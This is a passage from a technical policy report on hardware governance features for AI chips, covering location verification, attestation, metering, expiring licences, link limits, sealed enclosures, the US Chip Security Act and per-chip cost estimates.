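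RAND, a research institute, published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues ten days later. Its abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips. A later paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), credits the RAND team with expiring licences and with "fixed sets" of chips that can exchange data quickly only with each other.

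The most immediate use for these features is export control. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers evade the restrictions. A feature on the chip could help show where a smuggled chip went or make it useless there. Governments might later use the same features to check that companies or other countries follow rules on training large AI models.

Some of the people working on these ideas have also worked on AISS. Srivastava, who led the programme's Trojan tests, is a co-author of O'Gara and colleagues' paper, and CNAS wanted DARPA programme managers to help plan the research. Most chip security protects the user's secrets from somebody else, but a governance feature has to work even when the user is the attacker.

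### Security hardware already in AI chips

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU launched in 2022, already has much of what the proposed governance features need. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists keys fused into the chip at manufacture, a secure boot process that accepts only signed firmware, and signed attestation reports. The H100 also has dedicated circuits for encrypting its traffic with the CPU, and counters that track arithmetic operations, memory accesses, data transfers and power use.

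Nvidia's GPUs also contain small processors that could run governance firmware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites a report that each GPU has 10 to 40 of these RISC-V-based cores. Some of them form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers.

An H100 therefore has the core functions of an AISS security engine, although it stores its identity in fuses rather than deriving it from a PUF. CNAS thought "moderate development effort" could probably supply the missing functions. It expected physical security to be the main difficulty and estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years.

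Some published accounts of these chips are already out of date. Ansari says the main limit of Nvidia's confidential computing is that it doesn't support several GPUs at once. But Asad and Grunseid ran it on eight B200 GPUs together, so that limit no longer applies within a single server.

### Location verification

A signal can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply from a chip proves that it is nearby. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a landmark server, a computer at a known position, opens an encrypted connection to the chip and sends it a challenge. The chip signs its response with a private key that no other chip has. The server checks the signature and measures how long the response took, which gives a maximum distance:

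maximum distance = ½ × round-trip time × signal speed

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 km a second, so a chip whose reply takes 4 milliseconds must be within 400 km of the landmark it is answering. A chip in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 km from Singapore, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a landmark in Singapore over fibre. Each landmark's measurement gives a circle on the map that contains the chip, so the chip must be where the circles overlap.

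A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls round-trip time "one-sided evidence" because a dishonest operator can add delay but can't remove it. The server can't distinguish a chip in Shanghai from one in Singapore with a bad connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a chip as being in a restricted country whenever the measurements don't rule that out. Honest operators would then need a landmark nearby, and a data centre that keeps its chips off the internet for security would need another way to show where they are.

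*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares several ways of locating chips. Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, who wrote it, consider a central system of timed replies the most robust and feasible, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They want a certified third party to run the servers and a single organisation to record where each chip should be, even after resale. That record would serve a similar purpose to the tracking data in AISS's Asset Management Infrastructure.

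To support location verification, the chip itself needs only a private key, a cryptographic unit and some firmware, and the H100 has the hardware for this. But an owner who extracts the key from a smuggled chip can load it onto another device in an approved country, and that device will then respond to location checks in the chip's place.

Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. This is close to the idea behind a PUF. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and a real system might have to tell millions of chips apart. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* also uses a fingerprint, combined with timed replies, for rented GPUs whose attestation functions the customer can't reach. This method offers weaker guarantees than a key on the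 chip and mainly suits cooperative operators.

### Attestation of chip and firmware

A timed reply shows that a particular key is nearby, but not what firmware the chip is running. To show that, the chip measures its firmware, usually by hashing it, and signs the result with its private key. The verifier checks the signature against the chip's registered public key and compares the hash with those of approved versions. Some chips also have rollback protection, which rejects firmware with a version number lower than one stored in secure memory, so the owner can't reinstall an older version with a known weakness.

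The other features depend on attestation, because a regulator has little reason to trust a usage report from unknown firmware. Attestation requires a root of trust, protected keys and a cryptographic unit, which AI chips with confidential computing already have. A new chip could instead use an open design that outsiders could inspect. According to Ansari, supporters of such designs recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra.

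Proving what work a chip has done is harder. Petrie and Aarne describe systems that two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are developing. In EQTY's version, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a record of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check them against the signatures, but the developer has to disclose a great deal unless trusted software checks the logs automatically. The developer could also run a forbidden job without the logging software and not report it.

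### Usage metering

AISS documents use "metering" to mean counting the chips a factory makes, but in governance proposals it usually means counting the work a chip does. The chip records operations, clock cycles, data transfers or energy, and signs the totals so that a regulator can check which chip they came from. O'Gara and colleagues report an argument for counting clock cycles because they are fairly easy to track and hard to tamper with, and because they roughly indicate how much training a chip could have done.

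The regulator also needs to know which chips worked together. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A chip running continuously at 10¹⁵ operations a second completes about 2.6 × 10²¹ in a month, so training a model at the threshold would take about 3,900 such chips running for a month. One chip's total wouldn't show that the training run had reached the threshold, and a developer who left half the chips out of the report would appear to be below it.

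The H100's counters already record most of the relevant quantities. Firmware could sign the readings, which Ansari considers the cheapest but weakest option. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware interfaces can reach them. A stronger meter would need new silicon that the owner's software couldn't reset. The closest AISS block to this is the run-time monitor, though it doesn't keep a running total.

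A regulator may also want to know what kind of work the chip was doing. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training from measurements such as power draw and network traffic, with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on operators who disguise their training as something else.

### Licences that expire

A licence turns the meter into a control. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a regulator or manufacturer signs a small file that allows one chip to do a fixed amount of work. The chip carries out three checks before accepting it:

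- The signature must match a public key in memory that nobody can change.
- The device number must match the chip's own, so that one licence can't unlock many chips.
- The licence number must be higher than that of the last one used, so that the owner can't use an old licence again.

The meter then counts down as the chip works. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows or stops until it receives a new licence. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, an unlicensed GPU falls to 1% of its computing performance. A job that normally takes a day would take more than three months, making a smuggled chip nearly worthless to its buyer.

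RAND called this "offline licensing". The owner can bring the file to the chip by any route, so the chip doesn't need a permanent connection to the regulator. Intel already sells a similar system, Intel On Demand, which lets customers buy licences to unlock extra functions on a processor.

CNAS proposed starting with firmware on chips bound for countries with a high risk of smuggling. The firmware would check the licence using security hardware already on the chip. But if a single processor does the check, an attacker has to defeat only that processor.

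*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of separate security blocks spread across a new chip, each with its own licence check. Each block would control a piece of logic that the chip needs in order to work. Ansari estimates that each block would need about 9,000 gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use up to 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. They would contain about 90 million gates, 55 times as many as the whole Caliptra subsystem.

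The design resembles logic locking, in which anyone who learns the secret key can permanently unlock the circuit. The off-switch blocks store only a public key, so an attacker who reads it would still need the regulator's private key to sign a new licence.

### Limits on links between chips

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so a regulator could let chips work but limit how many can be joined together. In RAND's "fixed set" proposal, the manufacturer authorises a group of chips to communicate at full speed with each other and only slowly with anything else. Ansari mentions a proposal to limit communication outside the group to 1 gigabyte a second, compared with up to 900 over an H100's direct links to other GPUs.

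An adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may exchange data with is more flexible than a fixed set of chips. Each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks another chip's identity before exchanging data with it. Only the regulator can change the cap. Repairs are also easier than with a fixed set, which needs a secure way to replace a broken chip.

Encryption can enforce either kind of limit. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, the operator first declares which chips need to communicate. A security processor beside each chip asks an outside authority for approval and receives the public keys of the approved partners. The processor then creates a key for its outgoing data and sends that key only to those partners. Other chips on the network can't read the data.

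Encryption has to keep up with the speed of a chip's links. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything on an H100's direct links would take about 3% of the chip's computing power if its ordinary arithmetic circuits did the work, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11%. Dedicated circuits would reduce this load. The B200 GPUs that Asad and Grunseid tested already encrypt data between GPUs, though with some loss of speed. Such chips would mainly need outside control over who gets the keys. Firmware might be enough for that, unless Nvidia's key exchange is fixed in hardware.

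These limits would reuse an AISS engine's identity and cryptographic blocks and extend the principle of its firewall from a single chip to a whole data centre.

New training methods may make the limits less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. O'Gara and colleagues add that an attacker might need to break only a few chips, which could then pass combined results between separate groups. Licences, however, require each chip to have its own authorisation.

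### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Petrie and Aarne's flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would move the checks to separate hardware. A guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip, test its work against agreed rules and sign a certificate that the chip had followed them. The certificate needn't reveal the model or the data. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes international agreements as the idea's most distinctive use, because rival countries may not let each other's inspectors examine their AI systems.

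In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. The rest of the chip can then stay secret, and the processor doesn't have to rely on data the chip reports about its own work. Designers could put this processor on the main die, on a small die beside it or in the memory. They could also build it into the network card, which already handles traffic between servers and which a data centre can replace without any change to the GPU's design.

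A guarantee processor could start from an AISS-type engine, since both need protected keys, signed updates and a random number generator. But it may need far more computing power than an engine designed to sign messages and supply keys. Petrie and Aarne would like it to be able to check a Blackwell GPU by repeating the work of one of its 192 main computing units, which takes about 0.5% of the GPU's performance.

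The enclosure has no counterpart in AISS, which covered only structures on the chip. A tamper-evident enclosure shows lasting signs if someone opens it, so it is useful only if inspectors check it. A tamper-responsive one contains sensors, such as a fine conductive mesh in the walls, and erases the keys or disables the chip when the mesh breaks. It probably needs a battery to keep the sensors working when the main power is off. Another version derives the key from the electrical properties of the walls, much as a PUF uses variation in silicon, so cutting the walls destroys the key.

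The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from each chip. Builders could seal a single chip, a server tray or a whole rack. A larger enclosure is easier to add to existing equipment, but it contains more parts that may fail, and technicians can't open it for repairs without breaking the seal.

The Department of Defense's *Secure Edge/Internet of Things (SE IoT) Projects* describes GUARD, a $4.8 million project led by Northrop Grumman, which also aims to pair commercial Nvidia GPUs with separate "root of security" hardware. The military wants to run AI on equipment in the field, where it needs more protection than commercial products offer. The added hardware is meant to protect stored data and check that conditions are safe before the GPU handles critical information. The University of Maryland is looking for weaknesses, and the research organisation Battelle is modelling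 the system's security.

GUARD aims to raise the combination's technology readiness level from 2–3 to 5, on a scale that runs to 9. Ansari describes levels 2 and 3 as plausible ideas without a working prototype, and levels 4 to 6 as needing engineering but no more fundamental research. So even if GUARD succeeds, it will produce a prototype, not a finished product. Northrop Grumman and Maryland also worked on AISS, but the project description doesn't mention AISS or where the root of security came from. A governance feature must withstand the GPU's owner, but GUARD wouldn't need to, because it protects the owner from attackers.

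### Firmware or new silicon?

Most of the features have a weaker version that could run on existing chips and a stronger one that needs new hardware.

| Feature | AISS-type blocks it could reuse | Possible with existing chips | New hardware for a stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Key storage, cryptographic unit | Signed replies to landmark servers | A key that is harder to extract, perhaps from a PUF |
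| Attestation | Root of trust, cryptographic unit | Signed reports on identity and firmware | An open root of trust that outsiders can inspect |
| Usage metering | Run-time monitor, key storage | Signed readings from existing counters | Counters the owner's software can't reset |
| Expiring licences | Root of trust, non-volatile memory, logic locking | A licence check in firmware | Licence checks spread across the chip |
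| Link limits | Chip identity, cryptographic unit, firewall | Perhaps control of keys on GPUs that encrypt their links | Encryption and enforced limits on every fast link |
| Sealed enclosure with guarantee processor | Most of a security engine | A new network card and a sealed tray or rack | A guarantee processor on the die or in the package |

Firmware is much faster to deploy, but secure boot accepts only firmware signed by the manufacturer, so a regulator would need help from Nvidia or another chip maker. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends staged deadlines because location checks can use functions already on advanced chips, while other features may take years of research. Ansari similarly rates software-based location checks as "near-term", metering and hardware off-switches as requiring research, and limits built into a chip's links as "speculative".

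Chips with the new hardware also have to replace older ones before they make much difference. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips stop being useful for the most advanced AI work. If manufacturers began in January 2027, the change would take 3.7 to 7.9 years in total and finish between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, so they were interested in network cards and other parts that data centres can add later.

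### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, is mainly about chip location. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" within a year of enactment on covered chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. The mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether a chip has been illegally diverted.

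The tracking mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspections of facilities, statements by companies and timed location signals, which are the toughest. The bill asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate on such date of enactment". This limit and the one-year deadline practically rule out any requirement for new silicon.

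The bill doesn't require most of the other features either. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the draft excluded consumer hardware, did not require kill switches, and left performance throttling and usage reporting for later study.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to questions about his account. The hardware already on Nvidia's chips makes his account plausible, at least for a basic system of signed replies.

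Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced. With advance notice, owners could move chips before the inspectors arrived. She also thinks the deadlines are too long.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Its supporters were trying to include it in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). In November, senators were considering adding three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed a Politico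 report that Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, had for the first time signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China. Rehman expected the final text of the defence bill later that month.

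## What would these features add to the cost of a high-volume AI chip?

For a GPU that costs $30,000 and sells in the millions, the silicon for a small security block adds about $2 per chip, and the design work adds $10 to $50. If the feature slows the chip by 1%, the buyer loses about $300 worth of computing. The full formula is:

added cost per chip = (one-off design cost ÷ chips made) + (cost of a good die × added share of area) + (share of throughput lost × value of the chip) + (per-chip cost of keys, testing and enclosure)

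Throughput is the amount of work a chip does in a given time. Better design tools mainly reduce the first term.

### What a current AI chip costs

The B200, the Nvidia GPU that Asad and Grunseid tested, has unusually good public cost figures. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, breaks down the total in *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory costs $2,900 and packaging costs $1,100. The logic dies account for less than 15% of the total, and other parts and losses make up the rest.

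The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 mm² each. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer costs $17,000 and that the yield is 40–70%, most likely 60%. About 64 of these dies fit on a wafer, so a good die costs $17,000 ÷ (64 × 0.6), or about $443. Two cost $885, or 14% of $6,400, which agrees with Epoch AI's own figure for their share.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang said a Blackwell GPU would cost $30,000–$40,000, according to Tom's Hardware, and later said prices would vary because Nvidia sells whole systems. Epoch AI estimates a gross margin of about 80%, which implies a price of $32,000. The institute assumes shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units.

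The cost of designing a governance feature is much less certain. Petrie and Aarne suggest a budget of $10–100 million for an outside group to develop a working FlexHEG system, so $50 million is a reasonable middle figure. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents that design chips, puts the cost of designing a leading chip at $400 million or more. The $50 million is about an eighth of $400 million, and 0.5% of the $10 billion that Huang says Nvidia spent developing its Blackwell-era designs.

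Loading keys and enrolling each chip takes extra time on the factory's test equipment. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* allows $4 for all the testing of a chip made on an older process. Allowing $5 per chip for the security steps alone therefore looks adequate, though an AI chip takes more testing.

### Three production runs

Putting a 2 mm² security block on each of the B200's two dies would add $1.11 per die, or $2.21 for the whole GPU. Each block would take up 0.25% of its die, and is twice the size a root of trust probably needs. A company could save half the added cost by leaving the block off one die, but if the two dies are otherwise identical, it would then need a second set of masks, which costs far more.

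The table assumes $50 million of design work, a 1% loss of throughput and a price of $30,000.

| Added cost per chip | 20,000 chips | 1 million chips | 5 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design work | $2,500 | $50 | $10 |
| Silicon | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Lost throughput | $300 | $300 | $300 |
| Keys and testing | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| **Total** | **$2,807** | **$357** | **$317** |
| Share of the chip's price | 9.4% | 1.2% | 1.1% |
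| Total if design work costs half as much | $1,557 | $332 | $312 |

AISS-style automation might halve the design cost, which would save the company $25 million whatever the size of the run. That is $1,250 a chip in the smallest run (45% of the added cost), $25 a chip in a run of a million (7%), and $5 a chip in a run of five million (less than 2%).

Some features, such as signing an occasional reply to a location server, barely reduce the chip's throughput. The total added cost then falls to $57 per chip in a run of one million and $17 in a run of five million. Automation would save 44% of that cost in the smaller run, but this is only $25 on a $30,000 product, so it is unlikely to determine whether Nvidia includes the feature.

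As a rough guide to what AI developers would tolerate, Petrie and Aarne guess that a cost increase becomes a significant burden at 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, at 5% if regulations require the feature, and at 20% if a company's leaders or a government strongly support it. The added cost for the two larger runs is at the bottom of the 1–2% range. For the run of 20,000, it would exceed the 5% threshold, and would still slightly exceed it if the design cost were halved.

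### Which conclusions survive other inputs?

The table varies one input at a time for a run of a million chips.

| Input | Range | Added cost per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Design work | $10–100 million | $10–100 |
| Wafer price and yield | $17,000 at 70% yield to $45,000 at 40% | $2–9 |
| Security area on each die | 1–8 mm² | $1–9 |
| Throughput lost | 0–19% | $0–5,800 |
| Price of the chip, with 1% of throughput lost | $30,000–40,000 | $300–400 |

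The silicon for these features would stay cheap even if wafer prices rose. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes the B200's dies, charges $20,000 to $27,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and about $30,000 for a 2-nanometre wafer, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* gives a rumoured price of $45,000 for A16, a later process. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* reports that TSMC has told customers to expect increases on every process from 7 nanometres down. At $45,000 a wafer, with a 40% yield and 8 mm² of security on each die, the silicon would add $35 per GPU.

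These figures understate the silicon cost because they leave out the lower yield of a larger die and the good dies lost when packaging fails. Including both raises the $2.21 to between $3.50 and $5, using standard yield arithmetic and Epoch AI's range of 65–95% for packaging yield.

The result should also hold for other companies' AI chips, because a security block adds to the cost of the logic die, which is one of the smaller component costs. Epoch AI found that across chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, logic dies stayed at 13–14% of component spending from early 2024 to late 2025, while memory rose from 52% to 63%.

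Some security circuits are also smaller than 2 mm². *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a module for computing on data that the parties want to keep secret from each other. The module takes up 0.384 mm² on a 7-nanometre process, or 0.046% of the die in Nvidia's older A100. The logic that enforces the security rules takes up 0.009 mm² of this, which would cost half a cent at the B200's price per square millimetre. Arithmetic and memory take up most of the rest.

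Lost throughput matters far more, and it is the hardest input to estimate. Asad and Grunseid's training runs took 11–24% longer per step with confidential computing on, which cut throughput by 10–19%. On a $30,000 GPU, that loss is worth $3,000 to $5,800. The higher figure is nearly as much as Nvidia pays to make the whole chip. Owners who only serve models might lose $300–900, and those who leave confidential computing off lose nothing.

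Valuing a chip at $30,000 favours this conclusion, because most of that price is Nvidia's margin. If Nvidia can make 1% more chips to replace the lost computing, the extra manufacturing costs about $64 per chip in the original order, and the rest of the $300 is Nvidia's profit. When factories are sold out, nobody can make the extra chips, and the lost computing is worth at least what buyers would pay for it. Over a million chips, a 1% loss comes to about $64 million at manufacturing cost or $300 million at the sale price. Both exceed the $50 million of design work, the first only narrowly.

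A designer should usually add die area rather than give up speed, because an extra 1% of die area costs about $9 per GPU, while 1% of throughput is worth $300. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting an H100's direct links on its ordinary arithmetic circuits would take 3% of its computing power, which is worth $900 on a $30,000 chip. A dedicated encryption circuit would cost less than that even if it were quite large, provided there was room for it.

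With these inputs, design work and a 1% slowdown cost the same at about 167,000 chips. Below that volume, halving the design cost saves more than halving the slowdown.

Volume can also change which design is cheapest. Zhang and Shen used their tool to plan a version of the A100's processor built from several dies. Each design below had the lowest cost per package at its target volume.

| Target volume | One-off cost | Cost of making each package |
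|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $51.1 million | $1,800 |
| 1 million | $56.5 million | $1,735 |
| 100 million | $174.4 million | $1,707 |

The middle design costs $5.3 million more to develop than the low-volume one but saves about $65 a package, so it pays off after roughly 82,000 packages. The high-volume design costs another $118 million to develop and pays off relative to the middle one after about 4.2 million packages. A security team also has to choose between higher development costs and higher costs per chip. A company making 20,000 chips should probably license a ready-made block and accept some waste, while Nvidia can justify spending millions of dollars on extra engineering to recover 0.1% of throughput.

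Keys and testing add little to the cost as long as the security hardware works. A chip that fails enrolment at wafer test wastes a $443 die, but a fault that appears only after packaging can waste $6,400 of parts and work. If a licence check permanently disables a good GPU by mistake, the loss is $30,000. One such failure in every thousand chips would add an average of $30 per chip, three times the per-chip cost of the design work in a run of five million.

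A separate security processor would cost more than any of the small blocks. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) priced a controller, based on an Intel Xeon server processor, for a group of GPUs. The eight-GPU version cost $2,779, or $347 per GPU, mainly for the processor, the switch chips and their circuit boards. These are old prices for a different design, and a sealed enclosure with tamper sensors would cost extra. They still suggest that add-on hardware costs hundreds of dollars per GPU, and that buying in volume would reduce this by a limited amount.

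### When the die is already full

A foundry prints a wafer one field at a time, and a single die can't be larger than the largest field, which is 26 × 33 mm, or 858 mm². The A100's die is 826 mm² and each of the B200's dies is about 800 mm², so both are slightly below the limit. But designers of AI chips want to fit as much computing hardware as they can, and on a full die a security block has to replace something else.

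If performance falls in proportion to the area lost, a 2 mm² block on each die reduces the GPU's throughput by 0.25%, and the buyer loses $75 worth of performance. That is 34 times the price of the block's silicon, and more than the design work adds per chip in a run of a million.

The real loss could be smaller or larger because designers remove computing hardware in whole units. Each of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main computing units, with its share of the caches and connections, takes up about 8 mm². A designer might free 2 mm² by trimming a cache, with almost no loss of speed. If the designer instead has to drop one unit from each die, the GPU loses 1% of its units and the buyer loses about $310 worth of computing.

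This also limits the advice to use more chip area to avoid a slowdown. On a die with no spare area, an encryption circuit that takes up 3% of the area and prevents a 3% slowdown provides no net performance gain.

The security block could instead go on a small separate die in the same package, perhaps made on an older and cheaper process. Zhang and Shen's tool did something similar with memory controllers, which it placed on 12-nanometre dies. Each extra die has to be bonded to the others, though, and some bonds fail. In their model, a design with 12 vertical bonds instead of 27 saved $80 a package in assembly, or about $5 a bond. One extra bond would therefore cost more than the silicon for the block but much less than $75 of lost computing.

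### The cost of a late launch

Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter ending 26 July 2026, or about $6.8 billion a week. At that rate, the company takes in $50 million about every 75 minutes.

A delay loses only some of the revenue it postpones, because many customers wait or buy the previous generation. But if a week's delay permanently lost Nvidia 1% of that week's data-centre sales, the loss would be $68 million, more than the assumed cost of all the design work. A month's delay that lost 5% of the month's sales would come to nearly $1.5 billion, or about $290 for each of five million chips. The lost profit would be lower, since Nvidia wouldn't have to make the unsold chips and one late product wouldn't delay all of its sales.

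Fixing a security flaw in finished silicon could require new masks and delay the chip by the two or three months it takes to make new wafers. *Design Conductor 2.0* puts a set of masks for TSMC's 2-nanometre process at over $30 million, or about $6 a chip for a run of five million. Nvidia would normally sell about $68 billion of data-centre products in ten weeks, and losing 1% of those sales would cost more than twenty times as much as the masks.

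For a small company, by contrast, the engineering bill is a more serious problem than the delay. A firm that sells 20,000 chips at $30,000 each over two years takes in less than $6 million a week, so it would have to lose almost nine weeks of sales outright before the delay cost as much as $50 million of design work, though investors may lose patience before then.

Much of the cost depends on when the company learns of the requirement. A leading chip takes 18 to 36 months to design. If the company knows about a security block at the start, its engineers can work on it alongside everything else, and the launch may not slip. A rule is more expensive if it forces a change to a nearly finished design.

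The company could also ship that generation without the feature and add it to the next one. That avoids the commercial loss but makes the regulator's job harder. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chips without governance hardware are harder to govern, and that more of them will be in use the longer the hardware takes to arrive.

### What advocates and industry say it would cost

Advocates' lowest estimate is for location verification in software. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the idea, estimates that a system that locates chips by timing their replies would probably cost under $1 million to build and run for several years. Spread over a million chips, that is less than $1 per chip. The paper recommends that chip companies first try the system on the chips most likely to be smuggled.

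This fits the formula, because most of the terms are close to zero for a system that needs no new silicon and almost no computing time. James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think the update would be much work for Nvidia (*Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2025). Nvidia has since built something similar, which *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* describes as an optional software update that uses the GPU's confidential computing functions and times its communication with Nvidia's servers.

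The servers may cost more than the firmware. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a different IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. The estimate of less than $1 million assumed only "several dozen" servers, according to Ansari, but at $25,000 each, forty servers would cost $1 million in one year. Renting ordinary cloud servers, as a demonstration on H100s did, would probably be cheaper. Spread across five million chips, even the highest estimate adds only $2.50 per chip per year.

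The price also depends on how much certainty a regulator wants. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* notes that ways to verify location vary with the precision required and with the power, performance and money needed to ensure a correct answer. A system that flags suspicious chips for an inspector can tolerate errors that would be unacceptable in one that switches chips off.

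Estimates for new hardware are higher and less complete. Petrie and Aarne estimate that research and a working design would cost $10–100 million, or $2–20 a chip if spread over five million chips. This includes 10–40 person-years of work on the guarantee processor and 2–10 on adapting existing tamper-evident methods. It doesn't include making and installing an enclosure for every GPU or server, which could easily cost more than the research.

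*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections under an AI treaty would be no more than countries have accepted for checks on nuclear materials, provided the treaty covers only very large AI projects in data centres. This estimate includes disruption to business but not manufacturing costs or lost computing.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees. The office expects the bill's mandate on private companies to cost less than $214 million a year. That figure is the legal threshold for a large mandate, and the office doesn't estimate how far below it the cost would fall.

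More importantly, the mandate covers only requests for information from companies that don't need an export licence. Exporters of advanced AI chips already need one, and new licence conditions don't count as mandates under the law. The estimate therefore excludes the cost of putting security mechanisms on the chips.

Industry groups say the cost would be high but haven't put a number on it. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, calls the proposed features "complex, costly, and unproven" in the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026). In July 2025, the association and other trade groups warned Congress that the bill could "come at too great a cost", Transformer reports.

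That is hard to reconcile with a $1 million firmware update if both sides are talking about engineering costs. Some of the difference probably comes from what they expect the law to require. Advocates estimate the cost of the simplest system that could work, while manufacturers have to plan for the possibility that a regulator might later demand new silicon, which takes years to develop and could delay a product.

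The larger difference is over lost sales, which advocates' estimates leave out. Neuffer warns of damage to "global trust in American semiconductor technologies". If tracking drove away customers who account for 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, the company would lose about $3.6 billion in sales a year at its current rate, thousands of times the advocates' figure for the software. Transformer says foreign buyers could turn to Huawei, though it also says Chinese suppliers remain far behind in quality and scale. Advocates reply that tracking could instead increase sales, because Washington might approve more exports if it could check where the chips went.

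Neither side has shown how many customers would leave. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment that would require an analysis, after consultation with private companies, of the "potential costs" of chip security mechanisms. Nvidia could supply the missing engineering figures, but only its customers know whether a location check would change what they buy.

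## Which costs remain when the design work is automated?

AISS mostly protects a chip's maker and owner against outsiders. A governance feature has to withstand attacks by the owner, who has physical access to the chip and may be a government. Design tools can insert the same keys, cryptographic circuits and monitors for either purpose. But the owner of an ordinary secure chip does much of the work of keeping it secure once it is in service. If the feature guards against the owner, somebody else has to do that work and pay for it.

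### When the owner is the adversary

Leef's account of a chip's life ends with updating and monitoring it in the field. The table compares how these two tasks and two related ones turn out with different owners.

| Task | Owner who wants a secure chip | Owner who wants to evade a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware update | Installs it to close a security hole | May keep the old version because of the hole |
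| Reports of faults and intrusions | Sends them to get help | May withhold them |
| Physical security | Guards the server room | Has free access to the server room |
| Retiring a chip | Has its keys erased | May report a working chip as scrap |

AISS designers had to plan for an attacker who had bought a chip and taken it to a laboratory. Most such attackers want money and give up when an attack costs more than it earns. Someone who would have to spend $50,000 to remove the licence check from a $30,000 GPU would do better to get another GPU. But a government that wants the computing power for a weapons programme may pay that and much more. It can also keep specialists at work for years and order a data centre to cooperate.

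Cryptography alone can't stop such an owner, because it works only while the keys stay secret, and the keys are inside a machine the owner controls. A sealed enclosure with sensors adds partial protection. It forces the attacker to repeat difficult work on every chip, and the attack may leave damage that an inspector can see. Tools that write RTL can't make the enclosure cheaper, since the manufacturer has to buy, fit and test one for every unit.

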